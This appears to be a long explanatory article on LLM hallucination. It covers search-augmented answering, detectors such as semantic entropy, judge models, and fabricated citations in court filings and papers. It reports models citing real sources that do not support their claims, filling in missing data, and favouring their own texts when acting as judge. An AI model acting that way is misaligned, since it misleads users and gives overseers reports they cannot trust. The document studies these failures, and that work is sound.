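| Query | The model turns the question into search terms, such as "Adam Kalai PhD thesis" | It leaves out the name, or adds a wrong guess such as "Harvard 2005" |
| Search | A search engine returns matching pages | No page gives the title, or the best matches are about another Kalai |
| Selection | Software keeps the passages that look most relevant, because the prompt has limited room | It keeps a short biography and drops the CV that lists the thesis |
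| Reading | The model looks for the answer in the passages | It mistakes the title of a paper for the title of the thesis |
| Writing | The model writes its reply | It adds a year from memory and gets it wrong |
| Citing | The model links its reply to a source | It links to a page that doesn't mention the thesis |

Many systems search by meaning rather than by exact words. An embedding model turns the query and every passage into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts about similar things. The software then returns the passages whose lists are closest to the query's. This can find a page that mentions a "dissertation" when the user wrote "thesis". But a passage can be on the right topic without containing the answer. Any page about Kalai's research will look relevant, whether or not it names the thesis.

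Small failure rates at different steps add up. As an invented example, suppose the search finds enough information for 90% of questions. The model misreads 5% of those good passages, which makes 4.5% of all answers wrong. For the other 10% of questions, it gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, which adds another 7%. In total, 11.5% of answers are wrong:

wrong = s·m + (1 − s)·g

Here s is the share of questions for which the search finds enough information to answer, m is the chance that the model misreads good passages, and g is the chance that it gives a wrong answer when the passages are not enough. The next table shows the effect of halving each kind of failure in turn.

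| Change | s | m | g | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 5% | 70% | 11.5% |
| Search falls short half as often | 95% | 5% | 70% | 8.3% |
| Model misreads half as often | 90% | 2.5% | 70% | 9.3% |
| Model answers wrongly half as often when it lacks evidence | 90% | 5% | 35% | 8.0% |

With these numbers, about 61% of the wrong answers come from the 10% of questions for which the search found too little. Teaching the model to decline more of those questions would help slightly more than the improvement in search would, although it would give the model no new information.

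To tell which kind of failure a system has, a developer needs to know whether the documents contained the answer. Google's *Sufficient Context* (2024) uses language models to label the documents for each question as sufficient or insufficient to infer the answer, and to grade each reply as correct, an abstention or a hallucination. If the documents were sufficient but the answer was wrong, the model failed to use them, and a better search engine won't fix that. If the documents were insufficient, the model should have declined to answer, unless it had learned the answer in training.

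The accuracy of the labels depends on the model that assigns them and the instructions it gets. One labelling prompt printed in the paper's appendix reverses the definitions of "sufficient" and "insufficient".

### What search does fix

Search works very well for short questions with a single answer somewhere on the web. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA correctly without search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with web search. The two tests may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the 46-point gap. There is little room for improvement, because about 3% of the test's reference answers may be wrong.

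Search is also the obvious remedy for facts that are newer than the training data. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) has 335 questions, each of which depends on an obscure fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. The facts come from sources such as film databases, earthquake records and lists of security flaws. Without search, every model tested got less than 2% of the questions right.

With search, the models still scored 25–40 points lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp, an older test of long web searches. People needed about the same effort for both, so the new questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. Some of the models' success on BrowseComp therefore probably came from what they already knew. But search clearly helped there too. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 20.4% of the BrowseComp questions right without tools and about 70% with them, counting a question as right if any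 of four attempts succeeded.

Documents can also help when a model has the facts but misapplies them, as the scientists' profiles did in TrapQA.

Low hallucination rates with search switched on don't always show that search is responsible. In a chart from OpenAI, five reasoning models with browsing have rates between 0.6% and 5.7% on three sets of questions that call for long answers. But Fan and colleagues point out that models in the GPT-5 family can reach about 1% on one of these sets, LongFact, without browsing. Such question sets tend to cover subjects that many web pages describe, so a model can do well from memory.

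### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The prompts instruct the model being tested to cite sources for its factual claims.

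The researchers ran 100 conversations each on law, research and medicine, and sampled up to five claims from each answer. An automatic judge looked up the cited source, including the full text of PDFs where necessary. It checked whether the reference was real and accurate, and whether the source supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as a hallucination.

One model, for example, generated the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the paper that introduced the test. The paper exists and the reference was correct. But SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time, so the claim is false. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

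For programming, the judge looked at whole answers instead. It marked an answer as a hallucination if the code used a package, version or function that doesn't exist.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
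| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.5, mainly because of large improvements on research papers and medical guidelines. Without search, the model had to cite sources from memory, and a true claim with the wrong source counted as a hallucination. The 84% rate for research without search therefore doesn't mean that 84% of what the model wrote was false.

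With search, GPT-5.2 Thinking did slightly worse on law and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. Both differences could easily be chance. GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on law also varied between 25.7% and 33.5% when Fan and colleagues changed only how much it reasoned. Still, neither result shows an improvement close to the one search brought in medicine.

The researchers also counted the two kinds of failure separately for research questions. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and claims that the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, false references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. So with search, GPT-5.2 nearly always cited a real paper, but about half of its claims had no support in the paper it cited.

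Fan and colleagues suggest that this happens because titles are easier to find than details. Many web pages repeat a paper's title, but the details often appear only in the full text. That text is usually a PDF, and the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they found. A model that has only a real title and perhaps a summary may fill in the rest with plausible details.

This also makes the two models harder to compare. Claude cited more encyclopaedias, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers, so part of Claude's advantage may come from citing pages it could open rather than from reading more carefully. Better tools for opening PDFs could remove some of these errors without any change to the model.

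The exact rates depend on the automatic judge, which also uses retrieval. It selects the most relevant blocks of text from the sources, up to about 1,500 words, so it can miss support elsewhere in a long paper. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims by hand and agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The judge matched their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. This agreement is high enough to trust the large falls in the table, but not differences of a few points.

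Long conversations create another problem because the model also reads its own earlier answers. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in first answers appeared again later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise from one answer to the next in subjects that required citations, but fell in programming, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower.

### Legal research

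Law seems well suited to retrieval, since courts publish their decisions and a lawyer can look up any case. Companies already sell AI legal research tools, and *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) assessed the leading ones. Fan and colleagues took 200 of their 250 legal questions from that study but tested general chatbots, so their results on law don't show how well a specialised tool with its own case database would do.

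Lawyers have filed many hallucinated citations in court. According to the analyst firm AIMultiple, a database kept by Damien Charlotin listed 1,598 cases of AI hallucination worldwide by 9 June 2026, with about eight more added each day. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a US judge found roughly 30 defective citations in filings for the businessman Mike Lindell and fined two of his attorneys $3,000 each.

Some of those citations were to nonexistent cases, and others misquoted real ones. A legal database search would expose a nonexistent case within seconds. To find a misquotation, someone has to compare the quotation with the judgment. A lawyer who quotes a case accurately can still be wrong about what it decided, and that takes longer to check.

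### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. The start-up Oumi tested them for *The New York Times*, using questions from SimpleQA. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the test covered 4,326 searches. The summaries gave the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and 91% of the time in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3.

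According to The Decoder, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support rose from 37% in the first round to 56% in the second. Oumi found that only 39% of all Gemini 3 summaries were both correct and fully supported.

A correct answer can fail this test because a summary usually contains more than the answer. If someone asks when a singer was born, the summary may also mention a birthplace and a first album, and the summary fails if even one detail is unsupported. When Oumi counted individual claims, the sources supported 67% of them. Oumi did not check whether the unsupported claims were true, so they are not necessarily false.

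The test may also understate how much support the linked pages offer. Google's links often point to a particular passage, and Oumi looked for support in those passages rather than in the whole page. It left out searches unless every link pointed to a passage. Oumi acknowledges that Gemini may have received other parts of the pages, or sources that Google did not list. The model might therefore have had good evidence for a claim that the cited passage doesn't mention. The citation would still be bad, but the model would not have made up the claim.

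Oumi used GPT-5 to judge whether answers were correct and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the sources supported them. People checked a small sample of these judgments. On 25 accurate summaries, HallOumi++ made few mistakes. Oumi sells a platform for building such models, so it benefits from publicity about unsupported claims.

Google replied that the study has "serious holes". A spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. Google prefers its own checked version, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi answers that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. This is a good reply to the complaint about wrong reference answers, but it doesn't address the complaint about unusual questions, because Google's version has the same kind of question.

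Google's objection matters most for estimates of the total number of errors. beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* quotes the newspaper's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question, but many searches are just for a shop's website or tomorrow's weather.

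Accuracy rose while support fell, possibly because Gemini 3 knows more and so more often answers from memory, then cites pages that are on the right topic but don't support the answer. Oumi's test can't confirm this because it did not compare the summaries with what Gemini writes without search.

### When memory and documents disagree

*LiveBrowseComp* gives more direct evidence that models rely on memory while they search. Its researchers are from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*. They first tested six models on BrowseComp questions without any search tools, and the models still got an average of 26.1% right, again counting the best of four attempts.

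The researchers then removed every document that supported the right answer and let the models search the irrelevant and misleading ones that remained. The average score fell to 6.2%, and every model did worse than it had without search. MiniMax M2.5 fell the most, from 44.5% to 8.0%.

So a bad search can be worse than none, because it can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. However, these scores count only correct answers, so a false answer scores the same as an admission that the search found nothing. The lost correct answers may have been replaced by some of each, and an admission does much less harm to a user.

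The researchers also found that more than half of the models' queries looked for something that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a document. When a search returned a document that supported the right answer, the four models in this analysis used it in only 25–32% of cases. This measure is strict because it counts evidence as used only if it appears in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds.

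These models therefore made opposite mistakes. They often ignored good documents, but they also gave up right answers when the documents were bad. A fixed rule such as "always trust the document" would not solve this. Suppose the model's memory is right with probability a, the document is right with probability d, and their errors are independent. If the two disagree, they can't both be right, and the odds in favor of the document are

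d(1 − a) : a(1 − d)

If a model's memory is right 70% of the time and a document is right 90% of the time, then when they disagree, the odds are 0.27 to 0.07, or nearly four to one, in favor of the document. If the document is a forum post that is right only half the time, the odds for the document are 0.15 to 0.35, so the model should use the answer from memory.

To apply this, the model needs good estimates of both probabilities. Its confidence in its own memory may be badly calibrated after post-training. The document is also hard to judge, since the sources behind AI Overviews range from trustworthy sites to Facebook posts. If several pages agree, they may have copied one another, and then they provide little more evidence than a single page.

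What the user wants matters too, since a summary should follow its document even where the document is wrong.

*SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of factual questions for which a web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its hardest set consists of questions that models such as GPT-4.1, which don't reason at length before answering, almost never get right. The researchers chose these questions for their difficulty, so the low scores don't show how often ordinary searches go wrong. The set is useful for testing whether newer models are better at weighing bad evidence.

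### When the answer isn't there

Even a perfect search engine will sometimes return nothing useful, because nobody has published the answer. The model then has to detect that its documents are not enough.

In September 2026, *Calling the AI bluff*, a study by the marketplace company Earn Honest Dollar, asked 16 models to extract details from web pages. The pages came in pairs that were identical except that one lacked the row containing the answer. Both pages included a decoy, such as "Was $493.00" when the question was about the current price. When the answer was missing, the models filled it in anyway 70.7% of the time. Telling them to leave such fields empty and not to guess reduced this to 20.2%.

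| Model | Made-up fields without the instruction | Made-up fields with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 35 of 36 | 19 of 36 |

The instruction worked because it changed what the models did when the answer was missing. A poor search or a lack of text on the subject can't explain the difference, since each model had the right page in both conditions.

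This was a small test with one run per model, and the decoys made it harder than most pages would be. Without the instruction, a model may have assumed it had to fill every field. The scores cover only the pages without the answer, so they don't show whether the more cautious prompt made the models leave out details that were there. And 20.2% is still a high rate for models that had just been told not to guess.

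Models may be least likely to decline when they have some relevant information but not enough to answer. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined less often and made more things up when the item was real. The researchers suspect that real items leave some traces in the training text, which make models more likely to guess. But *PhantomBench* found that models treat invented and rare concepts in much the same way, so this explanation needs more testing.

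If the grading explanation is right, a search that finds a page about the right person but not the requested fact could also encourage guessing. Binary grading would still favor a guess, and the page would improve the model's odds of being correct. Suppose a profile of a little-known researcher mentions a birthday party in June but not the date. The model's chance of naming the right day rises from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 30. A guess such as "15 June" would still be wrong about 29 times out of 30, but the model could now link to a real page about the right person.

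## Is the problem a lack of guardrails?

A guardrail is an instruction, filter or checker used with a model to block or flag bad output. The main guardrails against hallucination are an instruction in the prompt not to make things up, software that looks for signs of a false answer, a second model that judges the first model's answers, and a person who reviews the result.

Guardrails are a remedy, so their absence doesn't explain why a model makes false statements. If a filter had blocked the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 made up, the model would still have generated them, and we would still need to know why. Lamba and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey. They count a study as being about causes only if it explains what produces hallucinations, and put detection, mitigation and prevention in separate categories.

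Models can also stop making an error without any new guardrail. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes an analysis in which researchers gave 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 the prompts that had revealed 50 odd behaviours in earlier models. The new models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The prompts were the same, so the change probably came from the models.

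The guardrail explanation works best for instructions, because an instruction affects what the model writes in the first place. In Earn Honest Dollar, an instruction to leave missing fields empty prevented most of the made-up entries.

### Telling a model not to invent

When Naboulsi invited models to admit uncertainty, the share of answers with a citation fell from 67.7% with the neutral prompt to 31.9%. The total number of citations fell from 9,414 to 4,950. These figures include real citations, so they don't show how many useful references the models left out.

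*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) measured that drawback more directly. With an instruction to abstain when they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered a question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. The older GPT-3.5-turbo still had a hallucination rate of 6%, and adding a second safeguard only lowered it to 4%.

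The same study gave the models 100 questions from *TruthfulQA* with no supporting documents and counted abstention as the only correct response. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, and GPT-3.5-turbo abstained 62 times. This shows that newer models follow the instruction, but a model that refused every question would also get a perfect score. The questions are about common misconceptions, so GPT-4o could probably have answered many of them correctly.

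A prompt can also state a penalty for wrong answers. Some prompts in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and minus 100 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. But Kalai and colleagues' experiment with smaller penalties suggests that models don't reliably follow such scoring rules.

### Asking the same question ten times

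Software can look for signs that an answer is a guess. The best-known method is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues presented in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). It works because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time it is asked. Asked what the drug sotorasib targets, for example, a model sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D.

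The method has three steps. First, the model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers. Next, a second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same. The last step measures how spread out the answers are across the groups:

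semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, and Σ means adding up over all the groups.

| Ten answers to one question | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All mean the same | 0 |
| Groups of five, three and two | 1.03 |
| All mean different things | 2.30 |

A system can then flag or withhold any answer whose entropy is above a threshold. The grouping step sometimes goes wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

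Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A version that ignored meaning and used only the probabilities of the exact wording scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

Those tests used 2023 models such as Llama 2, and later comparisons have been less favourable. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. The table gives their average AUROC on question answering.

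| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Word overlap between several answers | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities of a single answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best detector using internal activity | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

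Semantic entropy did worse than checking the probability the model assigned to its single answer, which also takes much less compute. The comparison may be a little unfair to semantic entropy, because Li and colleagues used five answers instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions. The last row slightly overstates performance, because it uses the best detector for each model, chosen after the results were known. Those detectors also need access to the model's internal activity, which users of a closed chatbot don't have. On summaries, none of the 16 detectors scored above 0.70 for any of these models.

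Results also vary widely between studies. On trivia questions, semantic entropy scored 0.884 for Llama 3.2 3B in one 2026 study and 0.691 in another, *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), where a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.836. But the second study tested compressed models on 200 questions, and Llama got only 12 right, so the difference between the two detectors could be due to chance.

Combining measures seems to help. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other measures scored 0.825 in its best run.

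### Errors that never change

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the semantic entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not help with consistent errors, which a model might learn from a common misconception. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one test of Llama 3 8B in which about 12% of hallucinations were identical in all ten answers.

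Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but 0.36–0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is about as good as guessing or worse. Detectors that use the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors but stayed well above chance.

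This weakness may matter more as models improve. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The errors that remain in a stronger model are therefore harder for this kind of detector to find.

A good average score can hide the problem from a developer who needs a low error rate. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) set thresholds meant to keep the share of wrong answers below a chosen target in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. When they used entropy alone with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, the actual share stayed well above the strictest targets. The system had already withheld the answers that varied, and entropy did not distinguish right from wrong among the rest. Adding a classifier trained on the model's right and wrong answers brought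 the results much closer to the targets. They tested only short answers from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### A second model as judge

A second model may not make the same mistakes as the first. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference to detect errors, by feeding one model's answers to another and training a classifier on the second model's internal activity. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.879 when Llama 3.1 70B was the second model. Even a model with 3 billion parameters raised it to about 0.84.

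Most judges in use only read an answer and give a verdict. If neither the judge nor the model that wrote the answer has learned an obscure fact, the verdict may also be a guess, unless the judge can look the fact up. The analysis of 50 behaviours also found that newer models favour their own texts over those of people and other models more strongly than older models do. A developer who uses the same model as writer and judge therefore risks lenient verdicts.

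Search gives the judge evidence, but searches can fail. When Naboulsi first checked citations against five scholarly and legal databases, the results matched hand-checked labels only 46% of the time, partly because the databases are incomplete. A judge with web search then re-examined the doubtful citations, but its searches worked less well during part of the study, and it marked some real works as fake because it couldn't find them.

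### Most flags can be false alarms

Even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones if most claims are true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector that catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones would flag 40 false claims and 95 true ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 10 | 50 |
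| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags, about 30%, are correct. If the system blocks everything it flags, it withholds 95 true claims to stop 40 false ones, and 10 false claims still get through. A detector this accurate would typically have an AUROC of at least 0.85, higher than any in the question-answering table above.

The flags become less reliable as the model improves. If only ten of the 1,000 claims are false, the same detector raises 107 flags, and only eight are right. A reviewer who sees so many false alarms may reasonably stop checking the flags carefully.

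### Do people check?

Human review has an advantage over every detector because a person can open the source. Yet Damien Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI hallucinations had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The database mostly counts cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and it does not include fake citations that nobody noticed.

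Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation. But more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Getting caught doesn't always make lawyers more careful. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group who filed a brief citing fake cases, then a corrected version citing more fake cases.

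Judges have made the same mistake. In October 2026, a US appeals court removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case. An order by the judge had contained a nonexistent decision, made-up quotations from a law and statements by fictitious people. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and that the judge called the errors "clerical".

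These cases don't show how often people check, because nobody counts the fake citations that lawyers find and delete before filing. Scientific papers give a better idea of how many fake citations get past reviewers, since researchers can audit millions of papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

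A separate audit in *The Lancet* found far fewer fabricated references, 4,046 out of 97.1 million checked in biomedical papers published since 2023, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the audit covered fewer fields and counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all four databases searched. The rate it found rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026. Publishers had not responded in 98.4% of the affected papers. Language models are the likely cause, though companies that sell fake papers may account for some of the increase.

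The audit's lead author, Maxim Topaz, had studied AI for 15 years. He began the audit after an AI app added a fake citation to one of his own papers. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it, he told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. Peer reviewers mainly judge a paper's argument and methods, and may assume that the author has read the references.

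### The case for several layers

Defenders of guardrails can accept all this and still say that checks are worth having. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* argues that the goal in medicine is to reduce risk through layers of safeguards, not to eliminate hallucination. The base-rate example supports this, since the check reduced the share of false claims from 5% of all claims to about 1.2% of the 865 that passed. A second check that caught 70% of the remaining ten false claims would leave three.

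That calculation assumes the second check is as good at catching the errors the first one missed as it is at catching any others. Two detectors that look for variation in the model's answers would both miss errors that the model repeats consistently. A database lookup is a better second layer, because a nonexistent case won't be in the database, however confidently the model cites it.

Lawyers already have such a tool. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million in its own collection and flags any it can't find. Users can also connect the collection to a chatbot, so the model looks up real cases before it writes. Hicks, writing for the project, doesn't say how many fake citations this has prevented.

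Charlotin's quarterly figures are the best sign that harm is falling. He recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better models and tools, so the decline is not evidence for guardrails alone.

Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only 712 in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). He must therefore have added more than 200 older cases since then, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

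A lookup also can't catch the misuse of a real case. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had since set aside.
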